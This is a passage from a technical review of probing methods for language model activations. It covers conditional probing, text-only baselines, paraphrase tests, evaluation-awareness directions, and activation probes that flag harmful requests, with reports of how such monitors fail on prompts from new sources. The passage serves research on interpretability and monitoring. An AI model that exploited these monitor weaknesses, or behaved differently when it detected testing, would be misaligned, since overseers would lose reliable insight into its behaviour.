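A probe on the layer alone gets the 10 exceptions right and guesses on the other 90, so it scores about 55. A probe that adds the layer's coordinate to the embedding's is always right. For an exception whose true label is yes, the embedding contributes −1 and the layer +3, for a total of +2. The layer therefore raises the score by 10, from 90 to 100, even though subtracting the embedding's score from the layer's gives 55 − 90 = −35, which makes the layer look useless.

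Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed measuring this second quantity. They train one probe on the embedding *B* joined end to end with the layer's vector *h*, train another on the embedding joined to a row of zeros, and subtract:

$$\text{Perf}\big([B;\,h^{(\ell)}]\big) - \text{Perf}\big([B;\,0]\big)$$

Perf is the score on test data, and the zeros only keep the two probes' inputs the same length. Both probes receive the embedding, so the measured contribution of the layer does not depend on whether the layer repeats the embedding's information or drops it.

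The difference between the conditional result and the plain one is informative too:

$$\text{Perf}\big([B;\,h^{(\ell)}]\big) - \text{Perf}\big(h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

This is how much the embedding would still add to the layer, which measures how much relevant word information the layer has lost or made hard to read. In the example it is 45 points. If a layer keeps all the relevant word information, the two methods agree.

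The choice of baseline embedding matters for concept directions. Hewitt and colleagues label individual words in most of their tasks, so they use the embedding of the word being labeled. For sentiment, they average the embeddings of all the words in the sentence. Many concept probes read only the last token. If the baseline were that token's own embedding, every earlier word that attention had copied forward, including "terrible", would count as information added by the layer. The baseline for a last-token probe should therefore be the average embedding of the whole text.

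### Usable information

Hewitt and colleagues ground their method in V-information, a measure of usable information that Yilun Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. The researcher first fixes a family *V* of permitted probes, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains about a label *Y* after seeing a representation *R* is the average loss of the best probe in that family:

$$H_V(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big]$$

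Here *f*[*R*](*Y*) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label, and "inf" means the lowest value that any probe in the family can reach. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty, and the conditional version starts from what the embedding has already explained:

$$I_V(R \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid R)$$

$$I_V(h \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, h)$$

In the example with 100 tokens, the label carries one bit of information. A linear probe recovers 0.53 bits from the embedding, 0.10 from the layer, and the full bit from both together. Subtracting the embedding's result from the layer's gives −0.43 bits. Conditional probing subtracts the embedding's result from the result for both, which gives +0.47 bits.

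Ordinary mutual information is the special case in which *V* contains every possible function, however complicated. It can't serve here because any reversible recoding leaves it unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues point out that an encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the readable version has. A table that gives every sentence its own whole number has as much with any property as BERT's vectors do. Conditioning on the whole text doesn't help. The model computes its vectors from the text, so someone who had the text and unlimited skill would learn nothing from any layer:

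$$I(Y;\,h^{(\ell)} \mid X) = 0 \quad \text{for every } \ell$$

In Leung's negation prompts, restricting the analysis to simple probes reveals a change between layers that mutual information does not. The words of each prompt determine its label, so the mutual information is one bit at both layer 0 and layer 8. The usable information rose from roughly zero to nearly one bit because the layers in between made the answer accessible to a linear probe.

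In theory, conditional usable information is never negative, because a probe can give the layer a weight of zero. Real probes learn from limited data, so measured values are sometimes slightly negative.

### Part of speech fades less than it seemed to

Hewitt and colleagues first used the method to answer a question from the control-task work. They asked whether ELMo's second recurrent layer contains less information about part of speech than its first, or only less about word identity. The table gives their results in bits.

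| Property | Plain, layer 1 | Plain, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, conditioning on the embedding reduces the difference between the layers from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so about half of the apparent decline from the first layer to the second was lost word identity. The first layer still scores slightly higher, although the second scored higher on selectivity.

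They then tested all twelve layers of RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT. When they subtracted the embedding's score from each layer's score, part-of-speech information appeared to decay in the later layers. When they conditioned on the embedding instead, the information that the embedding doesn't supply lasted much deeper into the network, and only the information already in the embedding decayed. Conditioning also narrowed the differences between layers for grammatical relations.

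The curves for named entities and sentiment didn't change between the two methods. Since the gap between the methods measures lost word information, RoBERTa's layers must have kept most of the sentiment information in the embeddings. We would expect this if an approving word's contribution stayed in the residual stream, and a sentiment probe on a late layer can therefore still rely on that information. But the ELMo results show that the layers also add about 0.13 to 0.17 bits beyond a linear reading of the averaged word vectors.

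### One layer of two newer models

ELMo and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and unlike today's chat models, they also use the words after a given position. The nearest test on more recent models is in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026). They used the layer 70% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether each model's answer was wrong. Their baseline is much richer than an embedding. It includes TF-IDF on the question and answer, the probabilities the model gave its own tokens, and how well repeated answers agreed. The models had to recall the catalogue number of a security weakness in one task and answer multiple-choice questions in the other.

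| Model and task | Baseline AUROC | Layer alone | Both | Plain difference | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | −0.045 | +0.002 |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | −0.056 | +0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | +0.009 | +0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | +0.045 | +0.060 |

The sign flips on recall, as it did in the example with 100 tokens, but the gains are tiny. The layer looks excellent by itself, with an AUROC above 0.91, but the catalogue number alone identified nearly all the invented ones.

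The gain also depends on how much the baseline includes. Llama tends to explain its multiple-choice answers, and when Li, Ma and Wang added the full text of these responses to the baseline, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. When they removed the token probabilities and agreement scores from the baseline, the gain rose only because the baseline got worse.

Their procedure differs from Hewitt and colleagues' in one way that could hide a real contribution from the layer. They first reduce the layer to a single score, trained to predict errors by itself, and then combine that score with those from the baseline. The first step would discard a direction in the layer that doesn't predict errors alone but corrects for noise in the baseline, though a probe on the joined vectors could use it. They also tested only one layer per model, so their results give no depth profile.

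### Floors and ceilings

In October 2026, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposed replacing the embedding with any set of simple inputs that the researcher declares in advance. For a target *T*, Garg calls the best score achievable from those inputs *O* the floor, and the best score achievable from the full input *I* the ceiling:

$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

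Each is a share of the variation in *T*, from 0 to 1. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom it recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

where "probe" stands for the share of the variation in *T* that the probe explains. For labels, Garg uses accuracy in place of these shares. Replacing the probe on the layer with one that reads both the layer and *O* gives the conditional version.

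The board game Othello shows why a declared set is useful. A disc changes colour when the opponent traps it between two others, so working out the board from a list of moves requires tracking those flips. Garg's richest floor records who placed each disc but ignores flips, so any accuracy above it must come from tracking them. In a small transformer trained on Othello moves, a linear probe on one layer classified squares as black, white or empty with 74.5% accuracy. The floor features alone gave 76.8%, and adding the layer to them did not change that. When the labels were "mine" and "theirs" from the point of view of the player to move, the probe reached 98.6%, and adding the layer to the floor features raised accuracy by 18 points.

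Garg also computed text-only floors for several well-known probes on Llama 2. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had found that a linear probe could predict the coordinates of places from their names. For places around the world, runs of two to four characters in the name explain 61% of the variation. The probes explain 88% to 91%, and that gain is 70% to 77% of the variation left above the floor. For places within New York City, the floor is 33% and the probes explained 22% in the smallest model and 36% in the largest, so borough names and street numbers may account for all of the probes' success. Other probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and social status from conversations with 94% to 98% accuracy, while text classifiers reached 92% to 98%. GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama 2 wrote those conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the data can't show whether Llama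 2 forms a representation of its users.

Jin and colleagues reported concept depths for three datasets of true and false statements. Accuracy levelled off earliest for CommonClaim, then for statements about cities, and last for CounterFact. On versions of these datasets, Garg's text classifiers set floors of 62% for CommonClaim, 46% for cities and 53% for CounterFact, where guessing gives about 50%. Word cues may have helped CommonClaim level off early, but they can't explain why cities came before CounterFact, because the text classifiers did worse on cities.

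In a sweep over one dataset, the floor and ceiling are constants, so normalising shifts and stretches the curve without moving its peaks. Only the conditional version can change the shape. The ceiling is more useful for comparing datasets. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies, then tested them on noisier data. For one hidden quantity, the share of the headroom recovered stayed at 0.95, but the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The gain fell because the noisier data contained less information about the quantity, which reduced the headroom from 0.62 to 0.33.

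Garg couldn't estimate a ceiling for the Llama 2 probes and set it to 1, because predicting where a city is takes knowledge that the training examples don't contain. A ceiling of 1 makes positive normalised scores too low, while a floor from a weak text classifier makes them too high. The scores also become erratic when the gap between the floor and the ceiling is small. The education probe's normalised score was −0.24 even though the probe was only about one point below its floor.

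### Beating word counts with words

A probe can beat a word-count classifier using only information about words. Leung's layer-0 probe for plain sentiment was perfect on adjectives absent from training, where a word-count classifier was at chance. The 50-point excess comes entirely from the embedding table. The rule in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* would correctly count this excess as information inside the model, but the information is still about words.

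A word-count classifier also has to learn every word from the labels it gets. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), its AUROC for toxic text rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000. On a small dataset, part of the probe's lead may come only from that shortage of labels. A probe on the average embedding makes up for both weaknesses, and *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) includes one alongside word and character counts. The embedding-level probe in *From Encoding to Generation* scored 54.5%, almost exactly the same as TF-IDF, so the nine points that layer 11 adds are unlikely to come from synonyms alone.

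A gain over single-word embeddings can still come from short phrases. "Love" is a noun after "the" and usually a verb after "to", so one neighbouring word could supply much of what ELMo's layers add about part of speech. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites work by Jenny Kunz and Marco Kuhlmann showing that ELMo and BERT vectors contain rich information about the exact words around a token. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites the same researchers' warning that high probe scores often come from such cues.

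Garg advises reporting a series of floors, each with more information than the last. In Othello, the floor for classifying a square as black, white or empty rose from 62% to 66% to 80% as Garg added detail about the moves. For a concept direction, the series could run from single words to pairs to longer phrases. Pairs are harder to include, because a linear probe on the joined embeddings of "not" and "wonderful" would still add one score for each word and fail on Leung's negations. Counting the pair "not wonderful" works, but only for pairs that occur in training. To treat "not glorious" as similar, a baseline would need a small network that processes neighbouring embeddings together.

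### The same score from different cues

A text-only classifier can match a probe's accuracy even if the probe doesn't rely on the same words. The text may contain a cue to the property while the model has also computed the property itself, and on ordinary test data a probe using either one would give the same answers. To tell which one the probe uses, researchers need examples on which the cue and the property disagree.

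*Structured but Silent* (2026) tests this on probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On the ordinary test set, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B got 94% and text-only classifiers got 83% to 86%. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe fell to 60% and the classifiers to between 36% and 39%. The probe's lead more than doubled, so it can't have relied only on the cues that the classifiers used. But it still lost 34 points, which suggests that it used some of them. Similarly, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a TF-IDF classifier trained on synthetic conversations did much worse than an activation probe on other datasets.

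Comparing errors can show more clearly than comparing scores that a probe and a text classifier rely on the same cue. Garg's text classifiers got 99% on Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements, presumably because statements containing a pair such as "than ninety" are usually false. "Smaller than" statements containing the same pair are usually true, and a classifier trained on the first set got every statement in the second set wrong. The published probe for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained and tested in the same way, got 7% right. It made nearly the same mistakes as the classifier, so it had probably learned something close to the size of the last number. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter model got 55%, which rules out simple reliance on that cue but is hardly better than guessing.

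## Does the direction follow the meaning when the wording changes?

Garg's "smaller than" statements showed that a probe relied on the size of a number, because the words that usually signaled the truth stayed the same while the truth changed. Researchers can build such tests deliberately by rewording a text without changing the property, or by changing the property while keeping the words that usually signal it. A direction that tracks particular words should fail both tests.

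### Five designs

| Test | What the researcher does | Cell it fills | What a direction for words would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase transfer | Trains on original texts and tests on reworded ones | Different words, same property | Lose accuracy |
| Leaving a word out | Removes every text with a certain word from training and tests on those texts | Different words, same property | Lose accuracy, unless training included similar words |
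| Word swap | Puts telling words into texts without the property | Same words, different property | Respond as if the property were there |
| Minimal pair | Changes the property while keeping most of the vocabulary | Same words, different property | Barely respond |
| One phrase, two senses | Keeps a phrase and changes its context | Same words, different property | Give the phrase the same score twice |

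*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) illustrates the second design with moral judgements. A researcher trains a probe without any of the "betray" sentences and then tests it on them. This design is the weakest of the five, because the training data may still contain near-synonyms such as "deceive".

### Training on some wordings and testing on others

Neuroscientists use a general version of paraphrase transfer, called cross-condition generalisation. In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) applied it to recordings from monkeys' brains. They counted a variable, such as whether a reward was coming, as abstract if a linear classifier trained to decode it in some conditions could also decode it in conditions left out of training.

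An ordinary random split can miss the difference. Suppose film reviews come in two wordings, plain adjectives and short scenes. In plain reviews, approval lies at +1 and disapproval at −1 along one direction. In scenes they also lie at +1 and −1, but along a direction at an angle θ to the first. The spread is 0.5 in every direction. A probe trained on plain reviews then gets 97.7% of new plain reviews right, and its accuracy on scenes is

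$$\Phi(2\cos\theta)$$

This accuracy is 97.7% if the two directions coincide, 84.1% if they are 60 degrees apart and 50% if they are at a right angle. At a right angle, the model has two unrelated features, one for each wording. But a probe trained on a random mixture of both wordings would point halfway between the two directions and get 92.1% right, so a researcher could easily mistake the two features for a single sentiment direction.

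The formula assumes that rewording doesn't shift both classes in the same direction. A new style might well do this, and in that case AUROC is a safer score than accuracy because it doesn't depend on the old threshold.

Bernardi and colleagues found several variables in this abstract form in brain activity that was also high-dimensional. Abstraction and high dimensionality are compatible because each condition can have its own offset in other dimensions, as long as the offsets don't change the direction that separates the classes. The high-dimensional phase that Cheng and colleagues found in the middle layers of language models therefore doesn't rule out abstraction.

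### The test at every layer

A layer sweep needs only a small change to become a rewording test:

1. Write each item in at least two wordings, and include items with and without the property.
2. Set some items aside in all their wordings.
3. At each layer, train a probe on the remaining items in one wording. Score it on the set-aside items in that wording and in the other.
4. Swap the wordings, repeat, and average.

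Step 2 prevents a probe from recognising an item it has already seen. If a request about poison appears in training, its paraphrase in the test set will probably still mention poison.

The result is two curves, and the gap between them shows how much the probe depends on the wording.

| Score on the training wording | Score on the new wording | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High at every layer | Near chance at every layer | The direction belongs to one wording |
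| High at every layer | Near chance at layer 0, rising with depth | The layers bring the wordings onto a common direction |
| High at every layer | High from layer 0 onwards | The wordings share telling words or close synonyms |

An ordinary sweep would produce the same flat line in all three cases. The third case doesn't rule out an abstract feature in later layers, but finding one would take a more thorough rewording.

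Like selectivity, the gap can be misleading by itself. If accuracy falls from 98% to 80% on the training wording and stays at 70% on the new one, the gap shrinks from 28 points to 10 with no improvement on the new wording. Researchers should therefore report both accuracy curves.

### Paraphrases that keep the answer

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their main data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. To check that the probes weren't detecting style, they compared five versions of each answer, the original and four that began with a stock phrase ("The answer is", "To be precise", "In other words" or "Simply put"). At layer 20 of Qwen2-7B, the variance between correct and incorrect answers was 17.4 times the variance between versions of an answer (4,223.64 against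 242.80). Cho and colleagues conclude from this that the probe detects correctness and not style.

A probe that only reads words would pass this test too. Every version contains all the words of the original answer. Since the phrase comes first, every version also ends on the same token, which is where Cho and colleagues read the vector. Even averaging over all tokens wouldn't make the test much harder. Suppose the *N* words of an answer have scores that add up to *S*, and the *m* words of the phrase have scores that add up to *P*. The phrase changes the average from

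$$\frac{S}{N} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{S+P}{N+m}$$

*P* and *m* are the same for correct and incorrect answers, so answers of equal length keep their order. The variance ratio is also partly a product of the method, because Cho and colleagues measured it in a few directions they had chosen for separating correct from incorrect answers.

The probe scored an AUROC of 0.926 on the rephrased answers to questions absent from training. Cho and colleagues compare this with 0.998 on the original training answers and report a 7.2% drop. A better comparison is with original answers to unseen questions, where their probe for the same model scored 0.94. The stock phrases therefore lowered the score very little, as expected from such a small change in wording.

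In a much harder test, Cho and colleagues also trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. AUROC averaged over those three sets was between 0.39 and 0.66 in eight models, although probes trained on each set separately could detect correctness there. When they trained on several datasets and tested on one they had left out, the average rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models but stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 in three GPT-2 models.

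Subject matter and question format change along with the wording here, so wording may not have caused the initial failure. But the improvement suggests that the instruction-tuned models have a broader correctness direction that training on one dataset doesn't find.

### The prompt that defines the direction

The wording of the training texts can affect a direction even when the subject matter stays the same. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied evaluation awareness, the suspicion that models behave differently when they detect a test. Researchers usually look for it by taking the mean difference between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, put the same task text in all of them, and computed a direction for each of the 36 pairings in ten models.

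Two directions computed from the same pair of framings, but on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine similarity of 0.375. A researcher who checked stability only by resampling the tasks would see almost perfect agreement and miss the effect of the framing.

Noël also divided up the variation among the directions. About 27.3% was common to all of them, 39.9% was specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. These shares imply that 0.375 overstates the agreement between independent framings. Of the 35 directions to compare a given one with, five share its evaluation framing and five share its deployment framing. If all the directions have about the same length, the average cosine should be

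$$\frac{5(0.273+0.399) + 5(0.273+0.315) + 25(0.273)}{35} = 0.375$$

which matches the measured value. For two directions with no framing in common, the expected cosine is only 0.27, an angle of about 74 degrees.

Averaging over framings helps isolate what they share. By the same arithmetic, a direction from one pair of framings has a cosine of about 0.52 with the common part (the square root of 0.273). An average over six framings of each kind would have a cosine of about 0.83. Even the common part may reflect vocabulary, because prompts that announce a test are likely to use words such as "test".

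The framing also changed whether the evaluation-awareness score rose or fell with model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the sign also varied in two other model families.

The standard test set for these directions can't show whether they follow the meaning either. Its "testing" examples are artificial multiple-choice questions, and its "deployment" examples are real user requests. A word-count classifier separates the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël then took another group's published method and randomly swapped which text in each training pair counted as positive. The resulting directions contained no consistent information about evaluation, yet they reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. They could score this high partly because the method takes the best layer and ignores whether the ranking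 is the right way round.

Wording can matter when researchers apply a direction as well as when they compute it. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) rank candidate concepts by how well each one's direction matches a model's activation. Their prompts describe a concept without naming it, such as an object whose gravity traps light, and ask for a related fact. They put 1,518 of these prompts into three forms, keeping the description and the requested fact the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the right concept reached the top ten for 31% of prompts in the question form, 33% in the form that gives the description first and 43% in the form with explicit instructions. In Gemma-3-12B, it did so for 56%, 53% and 43%, so explicit instructions gave the highest rate in Llama but the lowest in Gemma. The rewording may have made the method miss a concept the model had formed,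 or it may have led the model to answer without forming the concept.

### The same verb in a moral and an immoral act

Reblitz-Richardson's experiment leaves a whole type of sentence out of training, which is stricter than leaving out one word. Earlier moral probes often used pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", which a word-count classifier gets 86% right. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 new pairs that keep the verb and change a word or two elsewhere:

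| Group | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Lying to one's parents | To "protect" or "humiliate" a brother |
| Target | Giving away the last loaf of bread | To a "hungry" or "wealthy" stranger |
| Consequence | Keeping a secret | To keep a sister "safe" or "hurt" |
| Role | A judge accepting a gift to free a prisoner | Who is "innocent" or "guilty" |

On these pairs, a classifier based on word counts was 63% accurate, while a probe at layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, was 85.8% accurate. Reblitz-Richardson then trained both kinds of classifier on three groups and tested them on the fourth. The probes averaged 84.8%, almost the same as before, and the word-count classifiers averaged 59.8%.

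Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model reads moral value from context, and that a probe relying on the identity of the changed words couldn't do this. The second claim holds for a probe that memorises words, but not for one that uses similarities between them. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all unpleasant words, and Kozlowski and colleagues found that the main axis among 28 scales of meaning in Gemma's embeddings runs from bad to good. A probe could learn that axis from three groups and apply it to the fourth, while a word-count classifier could not. The groups also overlap, since "protect" marks a moral act in both the motive and the role group.

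The target group is harder to explain by how pleasant the words are. "Hungry" is a less pleasant word than "wealthy", yet it belongs to the moral sentence, so a probe that tracked only pleasantness should get such pairs backwards. Accuracy was at least 80% for every group left out, which suggests that the probes found something more than pleasantness. They could still have found a lexical feature, perhaps one for vulnerable people, since the other groups mention a younger brother and an innocent prisoner. A probe on the averaged embeddings, trained and tested on the same groups, would show how much of the transfer comes from words alone.

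The layer profiles do suggest that the model combines words to some extent. Once training was under way, accuracy on the "betrayed" pairs was high at all 16 layers, while accuracy on the new pairs was best at layers 8 to 10. This resembles Leung's contrast between plain and negated adjectives. But the properties became readable during training in exactly the order of their word-count scores. The "betrayed" pairs came first, then sentiment (80% by word counts), then the new moral pairs, then grammatical errors (59%). Reblitz-Richardson therefore doesn't treat that order as evidence that the model combines words.

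Reblitz-Richardson didn't test paraphrases. Every sentence in the study is 8 to 20 words long and states both the act and what makes it right or wrong, so the results can't show whether the same direction would respond to a longer story in which the reader has to infer the motive.

### Telling words without the property

Researchers can also test a feature by inserting words into texts that lack the property. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to features that earlier work had linked to reasoning. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Researchers often identify "reasoning" features by finding those more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text, but step-by-step solutions also contain many words such as "wait", "but"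 and "let".

Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to be active on reasoning, inactive on other text that merely contains phrases like "therefore", and stable when the wording of the reasoning changes. The last two requirements correspond to the two informative cells.

In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. For each feature, they found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted a few into text without reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the remaining features, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that suppressed them. No feature stayed inactive in both kinds of text without reasoning and active in the paraphrases.

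The insertion results are strong evidence that many of these features respond to particular tokens, but they may overstate how many respond only to those tokens. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by its largest response. They compared that response with the feature's variation on the two sets of non-reasoning text, not with its activity on real reasoning. A feature that is barely active on ordinary text could therefore pass the threshold with a response far weaker than its response to a proof.

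Their theoretical argument gives a reason to expect token features from this method in particular. Suppose an activation has a coordinate for a cue such as "wait", along with many coordinates for the varied ways of reasoning. With a penalty λ on the total size of the coefficients, the best coefficient for a coordinate *h* is

$$z = \operatorname{sign}(h)\,\max\!\left(|h| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

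so the penalty shrinks large coordinates and sets small ones to zero. If the cue has size 1 and λ/2 is 0.2, its coefficient is 0.8, which preserves 64% of its squared length. If the reasoning part also has length 1 but is spread randomly over 100 coordinates, each is typically about 0.1 and most vanish. Only about 1% of that part's squared length survives. An ordinary probe doesn't have this weakness, because it can add up a hundred small coordinates.

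Gong and colleagues tested 37 pairs of concepts whose names start with the same token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee". A feature for that token can't distinguish the two concepts. To get a direction for a whole concept, they put its name in a fixed prompt and read the activations during an unrelated sentence that follows. The method passes a pair if each concept's description matches its own direction better than the other concept's. It passed between 19 and 26 pairs in five models, while guessing would pass about 9.

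These results rule out a feature for the first token but not one for the other words in the name. In the two largest models, Gong and colleagues retested the pairs that had passed with their method, this time using a simple average of the directions for all the tokens in each name. With the average, 14 of 26 pairs still passed in one model and 17 of 25 in the other, so words like "hole" and "coffee" may be enough to separate many pairs.

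Another example compares the same phrase in a sarcastic conversation and a sincere one. In Llama-3.1-8B, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd among the possible readings of the phrase in the sarcastic conversation and 4,930th in the sincere one. Word identity at that position can't explain the difference, but the earlier words in the two conversations might. A single pair of conversations can't rule that out.

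### What a paraphrase keeps and what it adds

A direction can pass a paraphrase test because the paraphrases keep some of the original words that signal the concept or replace them with synonyms. Researchers can check for both by running a word-count classifier and a layer-0 probe on the same split as the main probe.

Topic is harder to remove because it is part of the meaning, so a faithful paraphrase keeps it. One remedy is to use several topics for each emotion, as Keeman does. Another is to add a text on the same topic that lacks the property. A test for grief, for example, could include a factual description of how undertakers work. Rizwan and colleagues do something similar with their triplets, which include a near-copy with a different meaning.

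Language models that write paraphrases may also introduce a style of their own. Suppose a model adds "hypothetically" to 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. A classifier that looks only for that word gets

$$\frac{0.8 + 0.9}{2} = 85\%$$

of the paraphrases right. A probe can exploit this only if the same habit appears in its training texts, which is likely when one model writes both the originals and the paraphrases. Using one model for the training texts and another for the test texts reduces the risk, though models may have habits in common.

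Paraphrases can also make an abstract direction look lexical. If a model rewords "this film is a disgrace" as "this film has its weaknesses", the disapproval is weaker, and a direction that tracks disapproval should respond less. The same problem affects Ma and colleagues' search for paraphrases that suppress a feature, since a rewording that removes "wait, that's wrong" may remove a step of the reasoning along with the words. Human ratings of how strongly each version expresses the property would help. If the ratings fall along with the direction's score, the direction may be tracking the meaning.

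## Do probes for harmful requests read intent or vocabulary?

Researchers have tried most of the tests described so far on probes that flag harmful requests. These probes are attractive as monitors because they use activations that the model computes anyway, so checking a message takes very little extra compute. The test results look contradictory. Some probes miss nearly every harmful prompt from a new source, while others rank such prompts almost perfectly.

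*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reported the worst failures. It trained classifiers on the last token's vector at the last layer of models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Each classifier learned from one set of harmful prompts, such as AdvBench, and one set of ordinary prompts, such as Alpaca's instructions. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two sets was consistently above 98%. But a Naive Bayes classifier, which adds up how much more common each word or short phrase is in one class than in the other, scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

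Llorente-Saguer (2026) found in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that AdvBench and Alpaca prompts differ so consistently in whether they end with a full stop that punctuation alone nearly separates the two datasets. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed the final punctuation before training. A probe on the last token is especially exposed to this cue because that token may be the full stop.

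Wang and colleagues then changed the test data. They trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval, another set of harmful prompts, and tested on AdvBench at three depths:

| Model | Layer | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | First | 94.2% | 24.0% |
| | Middle | 99.7% | 38.4% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First | 97.9% | 23.3% |
| | Middle | 99.6% | 31.7% |
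| | Last | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | First | 97.1% | 32.5% |
| | Middle | 99.9% | 46.0% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 43.4% |

At every depth tested, the probes missed more than half of AdvBench. An ordinary layer sweep would not reveal this, because it would measure accuracy only on familiar data. Accuracy there is high and nearly flat across layers, which would suggest that these models represent harm from the first layer onwards. The sweep would also largely miss a change between layers. In Llama, accuracy on AdvBench rose by 18 points from the first layer to the last, while accuracy on familiar data rose by less than two.

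### A shifted threshold or a wrong direction

AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, so accuracy on it is the share of prompts that score above the probe's threshold. A probe that flagged every prompt would get 100%. Low accuracy can come from a threshold failure, in which the new prompts all score lower than the old ones but harmful prompts still score above harmless ones. It can also come from a direction failure, in which the probe's direction no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

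Suppose that in training, harmful prompts average +1 and harmless ones −1, with a spread of 0.5 in each class and a threshold of 0. Two quite different changes then give the same accuracy on harmful prompts:

| Data | Mean, harmful | Mean, harmless | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training source | +1 | −1 | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| New source, both classes 1.1 lower | −0.1 | −2.1 | 42% | 0.998 |
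| New source, classes no longer apart | −0.1 | −0.1 | 42% | 0.5 |

A new threshold would completely repair the probe in the second row, but no threshold could help in the third.

Wang and colleagues don't report AUROC, but they also tested the probes on Dolly, a set of harmless prompts, and this allows a rough estimate. If *h* is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags and *f* the share of harmless ones, and both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, then

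$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The last-layer Llama-3.1-8B probe flagged 41.7% of AdvBench, 29.0% of HarmBench (a third set of harmful prompts) and 14.0% of Dolly. From these rates, the estimated AUROC against Dolly is about 0.73 for AdvBench and 0.65 for HarmBench. By this estimate, the threshold was badly placed for the new data, and the probe's direction had also lost much of its ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

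Probes trained on a different harmful set, ForbiddenQuestions, did worse. In four of seven models, they flagged a smaller share of both AdvBench and HarmBench than of the harmless prompts in Dolly. In Llama-3.1-70B, they flagged 0.4% of AdvBench, 0.5% of HarmBench and 5.4% of Dolly. Moving the threshold is unlikely to fix this. Grammatical form may be part of the cause. As the name suggests, ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, so a probe could learn to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless. Such a probe would miss the harmful prompts in AdvBench, which are instructions. But form can't be the only cue, because Dolly includes many questions and the probes classified most of its prompts as harmless.

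Training on more sources seems to help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 sets of prompts, nine of which contain attacks or harmful requests. They left out one set at a time, trained a probe on the rest and tested how well it separated the omitted set's harmful prompts from a fixed pool of harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.983 for AdvBench and 0.809 for HarmBench. The harmless prompts differ from Wang and colleagues', so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but training on a single harmful source probably caused a good part of the collapse.

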